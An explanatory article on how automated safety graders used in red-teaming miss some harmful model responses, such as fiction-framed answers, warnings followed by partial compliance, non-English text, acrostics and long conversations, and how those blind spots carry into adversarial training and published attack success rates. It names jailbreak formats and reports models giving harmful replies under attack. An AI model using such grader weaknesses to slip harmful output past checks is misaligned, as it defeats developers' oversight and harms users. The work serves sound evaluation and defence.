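# How blind spots in automated graders shape AI safety training and fixes

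## How do automated graders come to decide which safety failures get fixed?

In AI safety, automated grading means using one language model to judge whether another model's responses are harmful. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon or a fraud, but the training never works in every case. Developers therefore look for failures by deliberately trying to make their own models behave harmfully, which is called red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which by the 1960s used "red team" when modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour.

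Each attempt leaves a transcript, a record of every user and model turn in one test conversation. For a while, people could read most of them. Feffer and colleagues describe how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, paid crowdworkers to attack a model and then published all 38,961 attacks. One full-time reader spending a minute on each would need about sixteen weeks. The testing company Gray Swan now says its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is based on 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, which would take roughly seventy working years to read at the same pace.

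Attacks also come increasingly from models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents an internal model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. OpenAI's reason was that human exercises take a long time to design and run, and yield too few examples to train on. An attacker model removes that bottleneck and makes the reading problem worse. Somebody or something has to do triage, meaning to sort the transcripts and decide which ones people read, rate and pass on for fixing. Much of that work now falls to a grader, a model that labels another model's response as harmful or not. (Much of the research literature calls it a "judge".)

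### What a grader receives and returns

Some graders are small classifiers trained for this one task. Others are general chat models with written instructions to grade. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second kind in an automated loop that attacks a model, trains it on the attacks that worked, and repeats. The grader is GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which receives a usage policy, one user instruction and one response. It returns a written reason and a score from 1, where the attacked model declines, to 5, where it does everything the user asked. Only a 5 counts as a successful attack. In multi-turn tests, the grader still scores each response against the harmful goal, and the highest score becomes the score for the whole attempt.

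Other developers have their graders return a simpler verdict. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document published with the model, describes grading models that check whether a response was "not_unsafe" under the relevant policy.

A grader can miss harmful transcripts or flag harmless ones. Suppose, in an invented example, that it labels 1,000 transcripts and careful human readers would call 100 of them harmful.

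| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Grader labels it harmful | 70 | 20 (false alarms) |
| Grader labels it safe | 30 (misses) | 880 |

A miss is a harmful response that the grader labels safe, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it labels harmful. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the grader labels harmful, here 70 out of 100, or 0.70. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that the grader judges to have produced a harmful response. Here it is 90 out of 1,000, or 9%, while the true rate is 10%.

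The 9% looks reasonable because the twenty false alarms offset most of the thirty misses. But the people fixing failures still don't see the thirty harmful transcripts that the grader missed, and they spend time on the twenty harmless ones it flagged.

An average can also hide where the misses fall. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful transcripts are short English exchanges, of which the grader catches 68, and the other 20 are of a different kind, of which it catches 2. Overall recall is 0.70, but it is 0.85 on the first group and 0.10 on the second. The second group is a blind spot, meaning a kind of transcript on which the grader's recall is much lower than elsewhere.

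Developers can calculate a grader's recall only if people have labelled a sample that includes responses the grader passed, and often nobody has. Gao (2026) remarks in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that researchers rarely check the grader behind a published attack success rate. When four graders labelled the same 596 responses, Gao found that their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.97.

### Four places where the verdict counts

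In a simple case, an attacker model writes a single English message that disguises a forbidden request as a scene from a novel. The model under test writes the scene, including the forbidden content, and the grader labels the response harmful.

That verdict can be used to reward the attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a model learns to repeat the attempts that score well. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid failure it provoked, such as a successful prompt injection, where an instruction planted in a web page or an email takes over a model that reads it. Each training scenario defined what counted as success. Verdicts can also guide a search without training the attacker. *CART* (2026), short for Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming, describes a search that starts with broad coverage, then divides its budget between under-tested risks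 and weaknesses it has already observed. If a grader identifies those weaknesses, the search will produce more attacks like the novel-scene one, which was flagged, but won't follow up on weaknesses the grader never flags.

The grader's verdict also affects whether a person reads the transcript. A team that can read only a few hundred transcripts out of a million will tend to start with those marked harmful. Research papers often do the same. For the human check in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), people labelled only outputs that the grader had already flagged. Reading flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms, but finding the failures a grader missed requires an audit, in which people read transcripts that it passed as safe. What people read affects later testing too, since Feffer and colleagues found that some organisations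 used the results of early rounds to choose which risks to investigate next.

The next step is remediation, which is any change a developer makes to remove a known failure. It can be a filter or a policy change, but in this literature it is usually adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attacks that worked against it, each paired with the safe response it should have given. The grader's score determines which attacks count as having worked. Zheng and colleagues kept an attack for training only if the grader gave the response a 5, a rule that admits the novel-scene transcript. They stored each attack with the request, the response and the judgment. The grader can also shape training more directly. When ReSI uses reinforcement learning, the model being repaired writes new responses to harmful requests and receives a reward of 1 for each response the grader scores at 3 or below,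 and 0 otherwise.

After a fix, the developer tests the model again. ReSI normally discards an updated model unless it lowers the attack success rate on 128 requests kept out of training. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) from earlier testing periods. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data.

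Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists decisions that such tests inform, including whether a model is ready to deploy and what the next round of safety training should focus on.

### One grader or several

Developers don't have to use the same grader in all four places, and practice varies. Zheng and colleagues used one safety grader both to admit attacks to the training data and to compute the final attack success rates they report. In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), a single evaluator model scores the defended model's responses, and those scores feed the rewards of both the attacker and the defender. But the evaluator learns from labels that several experts settle by majority vote, so its scores depend partly on judgments from outside the training loop.

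In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), by contrast, the attacker learned from the verdicts of a small model, Qwen3-8B, or of the model it was attacking. The final evaluation used the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B and, on unfamiliar goals, detectors from garak, a toolkit that scans models for vulnerabilities.

If the same grader is used throughout, it will probably miss the same failures at the end that it missed at the start, and no discrepancy in the results will reveal them. A second grader at the measuring stage might catch these failures, which would then show up as an attack success rate that training did not bring down. This is more likely if the two graders err on different transcripts, but Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B-A22B come from the same family and may well share some weaknesses.

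A single grader can have different effects at different points in the loop, because each point has its own cut-off. In ReSI, a score of 4 means that a response contains explicitly prohibited content but does not directly fulfil what the user wanted. Such a response earns no reward in reinforcement learning, so the loop treats it as a failure there. But an attack that only produces responses scored 4 never enters the training data or counts towards the attack success rate, even though the grader detected the prohibited content and gave it a high score. A strict threshold keeps doubtful cases out of the training set, but this human-written rule also excludes some failures that the grader scored correctly.

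### The hypothesis

In a second transcript, the user writes in a language other than English and works towards the forbidden request over several turns. The model's last reply opens with a refusal and a warning, then supplies part of the harmful content. The grader labels this reply safe, although it is partial compliance, meaning a response that refuses, hedges or adds warnings but still supplies some of what it should have withheld.

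OpenAI described its tougher benchmark for GPT-5 as multilingual and highly multi-turn, so graders do receive transcripts in this format. This does not show whether they detect the harm in those transcripts.

When the grader passes this transcript, the attacker gets no reward for it and has no incentive to try similar attacks. The transcript isn't among those that people read, and it doesn't lead to a training example, so the model never sees the safe reply it should have given. When the developer measures again, the same attack gets much the same response, the grader passes it again, and the attempt is recorded as a successful defence.

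The hypothesis is that failures the grader misses are neither fixed nor counted. The grader's blind spots would then carry over into the model it helps train and into the figures developers publish about that model. In the strictest version, using the invented counts above, training would remove the 70 detected failures and leave the other 30, and measuring again with the same grader would find none of those 30.

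The hypothesis concerns failures that a test provoked but the grader missed, which is narrower than the general worry that red-teaming overlooks things. An attack that nobody tries leaves no transcript to grade. For example, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges, and better grading would not fix that.

It could be false for either of two reasons. One is spillover, where training on some failures also reduces others that were never in the training data. A model that learns to refuse the novel-scene request in English may also come to refuse the same request in a foreign language. There is some evidence for this. The fixes tested in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also helped on a benchmark that was not used to develop them.

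Other methods may still catch a failure that an automated grader misses. Anthropic's safety assessment of June 2026 has sections on external red-teaming, a live bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws), reports from pilot users and monitoring of internal use. OpenAI builds some of its tests from difficult conversations with real users and continues monitoring after launch. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add incident reporting, which means systematically recording cases in which an AI system has caused harm. They also caution that failing to identify risks does not show that they are low.

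Some of these routes also depend on automated grading. Monitoring a public chatbot, like red-teaming, involves more output than people can review, and if developers use another model to review it, that model may miss the same failures as the first grader. Bug-bounty hunters and users can report failures that no grader flagged, but each sees only a small part of what the model does.

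## Which harmful responses do graders miss?

The hypothesis holds only if a grader's misses cluster in particular kinds of transcript, which overall recall figures like Gao's can't show. To find a blind spot, researchers have to run the same grader on several kinds of transcript and compare its labels with labels they have more reason to trust, ideally from people. They have done this in some detail for harmful answers disguised as fiction or history. There is more evidence on languages other than English, though it is harder to interpret, and very little on long conversations.

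### Answers disguised as fiction or history

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight graders label the same responses. Bin Safi took 100 harmful requests that the tested models refuse when asked plainly and put each into nine published attack formats, such as setting the request in a fictional scene or asking how people used to do such things. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and Google's Gemma-3-12B each answered all 900 prompts.

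The graders labelled each response "refuse", "gibberish", "comply" or "evasive". "Comply" meant that the response supplied the harmful information in usable form, and "evasive" meant that it neither refused nor gave any usable harmful detail. On the Qwen responses, the share labelled "comply" ranged from 1.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to 24.8% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Llama-3.1-8B never used "comply" on the 900 Gemma responses, while Claude Opus 5 used it 179 times. A developer who relied on Llama-3.1-8B would have concluded that none of the 900 attacks on Gemma worked.

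Yet Llama-3.1-8B did not look like a bad grader. Bin Safi used one of the eight graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the reference, and Llama-3.1-8B agreed with it on 78.0% of the 900 Gemma responses. But the reference labelled 644 of those responses as refusals, which are easy to recognise, so a program that always printed "refuse" would have agreed with it on 71.6%. The reference labelled only 128 responses "comply", so a grader could get all of them wrong and lose just 14 points of agreement. Llama-3.1-8B did get all 128 wrong, labelling 96 "evasive" and 32 "refuse".

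Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, has the same weakness when most responses are harmless. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a classifier Meta trained for safety grading, labelled 92% of a multilingual set of responses correctly but caught only 57% of the harmful ones.

The misses in Bin Safi's data were spread very unevenly. The table combines the counts for Qwen and Gemma responses. Its second column shows how many responses the reference labelled "comply", and the other columns show how many of those each grader also labelled "comply".

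| Attack format | Reference | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 108 | 3 | 0 | 40 | 73 | 107 |
| Persona | 45 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 20 | 43 |
| Fiction | 41 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 37 |
| Priming with examples | 30 | 0 | 8 | 21 | 24 | 30 |
| All nine formats | 280 | 8 | 19 | 95 | 152 | 270 |

Qwen3-8B caught 70% of the harmful answers that followed priming with examples but only 5% of those written as fiction, which fits the definition of a blind spot, at least relative to the reference. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B was also weak on fiction, although it caught most of the past-tense answers.

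Bin Safi suspects that the grading instructions cause these misses. They describe an evasive response as one that deflects into fiction, roleplay, a general overview or disclaimers without harmful detail. A small model that has to answer with a single word may label a response evasive because it is framed as fiction, even when it contains harmful detail. This explanation is plausible, but Bin Safi did not test it by rewriting the instructions.

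The pattern also appeared with 100 new requests and with a third model under test, and a small grader from another company, Mistral-7B, caught only 2 of the 280 responses. Size alone doesn't explain it, since gpt-oss-20b did about as well as the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The graders that avoided the problem were either bigger or wrote out some reasoning before they answered. The only grader tuned for safety grading also largely avoided it. Bin Safi did not test graders that choose only between safe and unsafe. The finding is therefore solid for small general-purpose models that give a one-word label, but it shouldn't be generalized to every grader.

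Volunteers who did not know the hypothesis also read a sample of about 190 responses. Weighted to represent the full sets, their labels put compliance at 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for the reference on the same sample. Part of that gap may come from the volunteers' instructions, which counted even a brief answer or common knowledge as giving the user what they asked for. But the volunteers' higher rates suggest that the reference missed harmful answers too, which would make other graders look better than they are when measured against it. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the volunteers, with 25.4% and 23.2%.

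### Answers that open with a warning

A response that partly complies with a harmful request gives a grader conflicting evidence. Government AI institutes, including those of Singapore, Japan, Canada, Kenya and the United Kingdom, jointly ran the broadest check on how graders handle such responses, described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The institutes gave two openly available models prompts in ten languages. A third model graded each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and people at the institutes then checked its labels.

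The people and the grader disagreed most often over responses that opened with a warning and then shared harmful content, which the grader often passed. In one example, a user has a lock of a named person's hair and asks whether it can be used for a DNA test. The response explains what condition the hair must be in and recommends talking to a lawyer. The grader passed it because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reader judged that the detail still helped the user get the hair tested.

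In English, privacy questions produced the largest share of disagreements, and the institutes noticed the same pattern of a warning followed by help there, so translation was not the problem. Vij and colleagues do not report how many such responses the grader scored or how many it passed, so there is no recall figure for partial compliance.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that an early version of another grader repeatedly misjudged responses that first refuse and then comply. This was probably because only 2.2% of the harmful responses in its first training set began with harmless text, so the grader had seen few examples in which the harm came late. The developers then wrote a corrective set in which 51.2% of the harmful responses began with harmless text. They corrected several other faults at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much this change helped.

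People also find these responses hard to label. Bin Safi's volunteers read 39 responses that the reference had labeled "evasive" and judged that 13 of them gave the user what they had asked for. Pairs of volunteers who read the same responses agreed on the label 85% of the time for one set and 79% for the other. Some of the apparent blind spot for partial compliance is therefore probably disagreement over what counts as compliance. But such disagreement should produce errors in both directions, and the institutes mainly reported that the grader was too ready to accept a warning as proof of safety.

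### Writing style

An attack format changes both the content and the style of the tested model's response. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) kept the content fixed to isolate the effect of style. They took 100 responses, half of which a majority of three human annotators had judged harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewritten versions matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. Four graders trained for safety grading then labelled every version.

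Storytelling raised miss rates the most. The grader from HarmBench, a widely used set of safety tests, missed 0.36 of harmful responses when they were rewritten as stories, up from 0.12. The miss rate rose from 0.50 to 0.70 for Google's ShieldGemma and from 0.02 to 0.12 for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 did not get worse, missing 0.04 of the original harmful responses and 0.02 of the stories. The news style doubled the HarmBench grader's miss rate but barely affected the others, and bullet points barely changed any grader's miss rate.

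These numbers come from 50 harmful responses, so the largest increase, 0.24, is twelve extra misses, and WildGuard's is five. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the effect is more likely to be real because Bin Safi's results on fiction, which came from different graders and far more responses, agree with it. Together, the results suggest that trained safety classifiers also miss some harmful content in stories, though far less than small general models do.

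Results for newer graders are mixed. In Bin Safi's data, gpt-oss-20b kept 37 of the 41 fictional answers that the reference labelled "comply". In two later sets, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a version that OpenAI tuned for safety grading, kept 139 of the 142 "comply" answers across all attack formats. Qwen3.8-27B kept 80 of 101 in one of those sets but only 22 of 41 in the other.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested milder changes of style. They had a model rewrite answers to questions about finance and other regulated subjects in ten ways, such as more formally, at greater length or with the conclusion at the end. Six graders nearly always gave the different versions of an answer the same safety verdict. But a grader that gives nearly every answer the same label will do this whatever the wording.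 When the researchers corrected for chance agreement, consistency was much lower.

### Languages other than English

A fair test of whether language affects a grader would give it the same conversations in several languages. PolyGuardPrompts, a public test set, comes close, with about 1,700 conversations in each of 17 languages. *HaloGuard 2.0* lists many graders' results on this set alongside their averages from six English test sets. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines recall with precision (the share of the grader's alarms that are correct).

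| Grader | English responses | Responses in 17 languages |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 81.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 68.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 83.6 | 77.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 72.9 | 74.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 80.9 | 80.0 |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 lose more than 15 points, while PolyGuard-Qwen and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b score about the same in both columns. The columns come from different test sets, so the gaps are only a rough guide. Harmful responses are also rarer in the multilingual set (16.6%) than in most of the English ones (about half). That lowers F1 even for a grader that is equally good in every language, so the table may exaggerate the losses.

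*HaloGuard 2.0* presents a multilingual grader that scored 83.1 in the 17 languages, the highest in the comparison, though its developers had refined it using the errors it made in benchmark tests.

Some graders might do worse outside English because of the data they learn from. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this literature, points out that multilingual graders learn largely from safety data machine-translated from English. Such data would contain few harms specific to other cultures. The review also cites a test in 28 languages where language models had trouble recognising harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions.

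In the AI institutes' joint exercise, human readers checked the grader in more languages, but the results show how often they disagreed with it, not how often it missed a harmful response. They disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of responses), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, they disagreed on 5% or less.

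French came out worse than Kiswahili, although graders are usually expected to do worst in languages with little training data. Different institutes checked different languages, often with few readers, so some of the variation may come from how strict the readers were. The Cantonese prompts also didn't include jailbreak attempts, which caused the most disagreements in every non-English language where the institutes tested them. Cantonese would probably have looked worse with the full set.

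A grader can also miss a large share of unacceptable responses while rarely disagreeing with human readers. On average, human readers found about 15% of one tested model's responses unacceptable. A grader that disagreed with them on 5% of all responses would have missed a third of the unacceptable ones if every disagreement was a miss, and none if every disagreement was a false alarm. The published disagreement rates don't separate misses from false alarms.

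In a smaller test, one grader was more lenient towards Farsi answers than English ones for two of three chat models. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, published by Mozilla.ai, tested the models in both languages on 30 questions, written by researchers, that asylum seekers or the officials interviewing them might ask. A grader called FlowJudge and one human reader fluent in Farsi scored the answers from 1 to 5 for compliance with a written policy. FlowJudge scored higher than the human throughout, by 0.43 points in English and 0.93 in Farsi for GPT-4o's answers, and by 0.43 and 1.18 for Mistral Small's. For Gemini's answers, the language made almost no difference. Another grader, Glider, was stricter than the human in both languages, so leniency towards Farsi is not a general rule.

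*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found that grading held up reasonably well in twelve South Asian languages. GPT-4o labeled 60,000 responses, and 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of them. Agreement between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.67. But kappa averages over all kinds of response, so as with Llama-3.1-8B, a grader can have a decent average and still miss many of the harmful ones.

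Researchers can also look for language effects without human labels, by translating a response and checking whether the grader's verdict changes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated about 350 question-and-answer pairs from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same end points as kappa. For questions about violence and other overt harms, Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts matched across languages 95% of the time, with an alpha of 0.80. For advice on regulated subjects, they matched 87% of the time, with an alpha of 0.46.

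Cohere's grader Command-A matched on nearly 99% of the advice questions but had an alpha of only 0.09. This happens when one label dominates, so labels match almost automatically and the few exceptions follow no pattern. Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that alpha can be too harsh in that situation. The good results on violence also deserve less weight, because the model that wrote the answers refused most of those questions, and a refusal is easy to grade in any language. Consistency is also a weaker property than recall, since a grader that misses the same harm in all six languages would get a perfect consistency score.

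### What the Chinese test adds

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of recall figures outside English. They wrote 538 risky prompts in Chinese and used 21 techniques to turn them into 8,877 disguised versions. Four large models answered both the original and disguised prompts, producing 37,660 responses. Three strong language models proposed the reference labels, a fourth reviewed their disagreements, and safety experts checked samples, with more checks where the models had disagreed more. Seven graders then labelled the responses.

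On the disguised prompts, the share of harmful responses caught ranged from 23% for WildGuard to 64% for YuFeng-XGuard. Llama Guard 4 caught 43%. Qwen3Guard, which can also return an undecided verdict, caught 45%, or 60% if those verdicts count as unsafe. PolyGuard caught 43%, but this is little evidence that it can recognize harm, because it also flagged 69% of the safe responses.

The seven graders did worst on acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out a harmful phrase. They caught between 0.7% and 13.8% of the harmful responses when the user asked the model to write such a text, and between 1.3% and 26.4% when the model had to extract the hidden phrase. This is one of the few blind spots common to every grader in a comparison. Yang and colleagues suggest that spreading the harmful words across lines breaks up the patterns that graders rely on, though they did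 not test this.

Acrostics also lower the graders' average recall. They make up 1,722 of the 7,040 harmful responses to disguised prompts, almost a quarter. Without them, YuFeng-XGuard's recall would be between 77% and 84%. WildGuard's would still be no higher than about 30%, so it misses most of the other harmful responses too.

The test has no English counterpart, so it can't show how much of this is due to Chinese. An English acrostic might fool the same graders. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 graders, also found them vulnerable to attacks that hide a request in a cipher or an encoding such as Base64, which suggests that disguise is a problem in its own right.

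The results on undisguised Chinese prompts are also inconclusive. Most graders rarely disagreed with the reference labels, but only 39 of the 2,152 responses were harmful, so a grader that labeled every response safe would have been wrong less than 2% of the time.

Some misses also reflect a difference in policy. Yang and colleagues count a faithful translation of a harmful statement as harmful. In their example, a model translates a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers. YuFeng-XGuard labelled the translation safe, and many people would agree. The graders received their own standard instructions, not the policy behind the reference labels.

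Other tests have the same problem. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their grader and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the test sets and 18.1% to policy differences, with some overlap. About two thirds were real mistakes by the grader. The labels could therefore explain a modest gap in recall between two kinds of transcript, but not near-zero recall on acrostics.

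### Conversations with several turns

Models fail more often in long conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a model play a user who kept pressing another copy for medical advice or weapons information. Across three models, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 15% to 44% of 51st replies.

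Llama Guard 4 supplied all of these labels and nobody checked them by hand, so its recall and the number of false alarms among the replies it flagged are unknown. The result still bears on the hypothesis because the grader labelled more than half of the late replies unsafe, which shows that it can still flag replies in long conversations.

People usually expect a blind spot because harm can build up over several turns while each reply looks innocent on its own. A grader that sees only the last reply would miss harm that a grader with the whole conversation could catch. The closest published comparisons test something slightly different. *Poly-Guard* (2025) ran commercial safety filters on legal test cases, first with only the user's request and then with the conversation. Recall rose from 0.296 to 0.317 for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and from zero to 0.011 for Microsoft's Azure Content Safety.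 The extra text hardly helped, but filters this weak on a single request are a poor test of how much context could help a better grader.

Systems built for whole conversations have more encouraging results. *Defensive M2S* (2026) describes a grader that reads a compressed version of all the user's turns and detected 98.0% of the attacks in one small multi-turn test set. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) presents detectors that track risk as a conversation develops. When they were set to catch 90% of risky conversations, one of them also flagged between 12% and 20% of ordinary chats. These systems look for signs of an attack but don't establish whether the model gave in, so flagging a conversation in which the model refused throughout would also count as a correct detection.

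Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, offer the most controlled multi-turn material, but for speech. They took 100 harmless spoken dialogues of three to ten turns and replaced a single turn with an unsafe one, varying its position, topic and severity to make 24,000 versions. These can be used to test whether a grader misses an unsafe turn because of where it occurs, but not whether it recognises harm that emerges only from several turns together, since every version puts all the harm in one turn. All the dialogues are in English, so they can't be used to test multi-turn grading in other languages.

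None of these works tested the multi-turn blind spot directly by grading the same written transcripts twice, once with the whole conversation and once with only the last reply, and comparing both sets of labels with those of human readers. The blind spot is therefore still an assumption, as is the idea that recall drops further when a transcript combines several turns, another language and partial compliance.

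## How does a missed failure stay out of the search and the training data?

Harmful responses in a grader's blind spot can drop out of the testing and training loop at several points. Some never reach the grader because few test prompts would provoke them.

### Mostly English prompts

Automated attacks often start from a public set of harmful requests, and most of these sets are in English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) contained only English, ten contained only Chinese, and five contained only Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean or French, with one dataset for each language. The other 16 combined English with at least one more language. The skew carries over into newer datasets, since 34 of the 59 from 2024 took some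 or all of their material from older ones.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) still relied on this count, and newer surveys have similar results. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) examined 27 safety benchmarks, nearly all multilingual or non-English. Only seven focused on low-resource languages, which have little digital text for models to learn from.

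A dataset can also list a language but contain very little text in it. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited the Hausa, Swahili and French content of 20 datasets. They found no native-language Hausa or Swahili material on self-harm or sexual content. They also compared Hausa and Swahili texts produced by the same translation process. The Swahili texts comfortably passed the translation project's own quality threshold, but a set of the Hausa texts failed it.

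Developers' private test sets may be more varied, like OpenAI's multilingual benchmark for GPT-5. But *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 top-ranked models with published reports. Of these models, 20 supported many languages, yet only five reports mentioned multilingual safety training and red-teaming.

Onuoha and colleagues link these gaps to attacks that still work. In one test of a 2023-era model, jailbreak attempts in Swahili drew unsafe responses about 83% of the time. When other researchers repeated the test in 2026, single-turn attacks of this kind had largely stopped working, but multi-turn attacks in low-resource languages still succeeded 42% to 71% of the time. Onuoha and colleagues argue that the remaining weakness lies where safety data are thinnest. That is plausible, but models generally fail more often in long conversations,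 so thin data may not be the cause.

### A search that returns to its successes

An adaptive search could correct a lopsided start by moving to whatever it has tested least, but many put more effort into what has already worked. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such search in detail, as part of a system built to find and repair safety failures.

In ARES, an attacker model writes each prompt by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a digital forensics expert wants detailed steps for making a deepfake, supposedly for a courtroom demonstration. The attacker also writes a harmful answer and a safe answer to each prompt. ARES then keeps only the prompts that the safety classifier ShieldGemma labels harmful. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful responses in the tests by Eiras and colleagues. If it also misses a harmful prompt, ARES discards that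 prompt before the tested model answers it.

The tested model, Qwen3-1.7B, answers each remaining prompt. A grader scores the answer from 0 (a complete refusal) to 5 (instructions so detailed that a child could use them to commit a crime). Separately, a reward model scores the harmful answer that the attacker wrote. A reward model rates responses during training, and the model being trained learns to produce responses that get high ratings. A high score for the attacker's answer therefore means that the reward model would encourage harmful behaviour.

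For the first 500 rounds, ARES picks its ingredients uniformly at random. After that, each ingredient has a weight that determines how often ARES picks it, and a successful attack raises the weights of the ingredients it used:

new weight = old weight × (1 + 0.2 × grader score / 5 + 0.2 × reward-model score / 40)

ARES counts reward-model scores above 40 as 40 and caps each new weight at 0.15. An attack that gets a 5 from the grader and at least 40 from the reward model therefore multiplies a tactic's weight by 1.4. ARES then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A tactic whose successes go uncounted gains no weight from them, and it loses weight in the rescaling whenever another tactic gains.

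Suppose a category contains twenty equally effective tactics, each with a weight of 0.05. The grader detects the harm from ten of them and misses the harm from the other ten, and the reward model gives those ten no credit either. Once each detected tactic has five top-scored successes, the undetected ten fall from 50% of the picks to 16%. After ten successes each, the undetected tactics fall to 3%, even though their attacks work just as often.

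Two features of ARES soften this effect. When a tactic succeeds, ARES also raises the weight of its category, so a missed tactic gets picked more often if other tactics in its category succeed. A tactic also gets some credit when the grader underrates a response, since a score of 1 adds 4% to the weight, compared with 20% for a 5. But ARES has no ingredient for language and tests only single-turn prompts, so its search can't shift towards other languages or longer conversations, however well the grader handles them.

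Adaptive search can make repairs more effective. Liang and colleagues repaired one copy of the model with data from the adaptive search and another with data from uniform sampling. On HarmBench, the first copy gave safe answers 95% of the time and the second 88%. Other attack systems also build on prompts that worked. Liang and colleagues report that FLIRT shows these prompts to its attacker model and APRT retrains its attacker on them.

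The grader's verdict can also determine when a multi-turn attack stops. In PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, such an attack ends as soon as the grader reports success (Song, 2026, *Scoring Scorers*). A false alarm can therefore end the conversation before the model has done anything harmful. A miss may matter less than in a single-turn test, because the attack continues and the grader may detect a more blatant reply later. But if every harmful reply includes disclaimers, the grader may miss them all. Song recalls anecdotally that such replies could get past PyRIT's graders.

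### Attempts that a grader cannot score

Sometimes a grader can't judge a response, perhaps because a content filter blocked it or the connection failed. According to Microsoft's documentation for PyRIT, when no part of a response can be scored, PyRIT's numerical graders return 0 by default, which other parts of the software treat as an unsuccessful attack. Developers can override this default.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, encountered this practice while evaluating PyRIT and worked out the bias it creates. Let *u*₁ be the share of successful attacks that the grader can't score and *u*₀ the share of unsuccessful ones. If the software logs all the unscored attacks as failed, recall is multiplied by (1 − *u*₁) and the false-alarm rate by (1 − *u*₀). When *u*₁ is larger than *u*₀, this removes a larger share of true detections than of false alarms, and the model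 looks safer than it is.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed. The grader can't score 30 of those 100 or 45 of the 900 unsuccessful ones. It catches 90% of the successful attacks it can score, or 63, and raises no false alarms. The recorded attack success rate is 6.3%. With the same 90% catch rate, it would have been 9% if the grader could have scored every attack. The true rate is 10%.

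These numbers are invented, and Noumi and colleagues did not measure *u*₁ or *u*₀. They expect *u*₁ to be larger because filters are more likely to block a response that contains harmful material. They also list hedged partial compliance as a kind of response that graders can't evaluate and that software then logs as a failed attack. If they are right, the most serious responses are the most likely to be missed.

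If a filter blocks a harmful answer, the user never sees it, so recording a failed attack describes the whole product fairly but not the model, which may have written the answer and would do so again without the filter. Microsoft has narrowed the problem somewhat by having PyRIT's refusal grader grade partially blocked responses normally. According to Microsoft's *True/False Scorers*, the grader counts only fully blocked responses as refusals without consulting a model.

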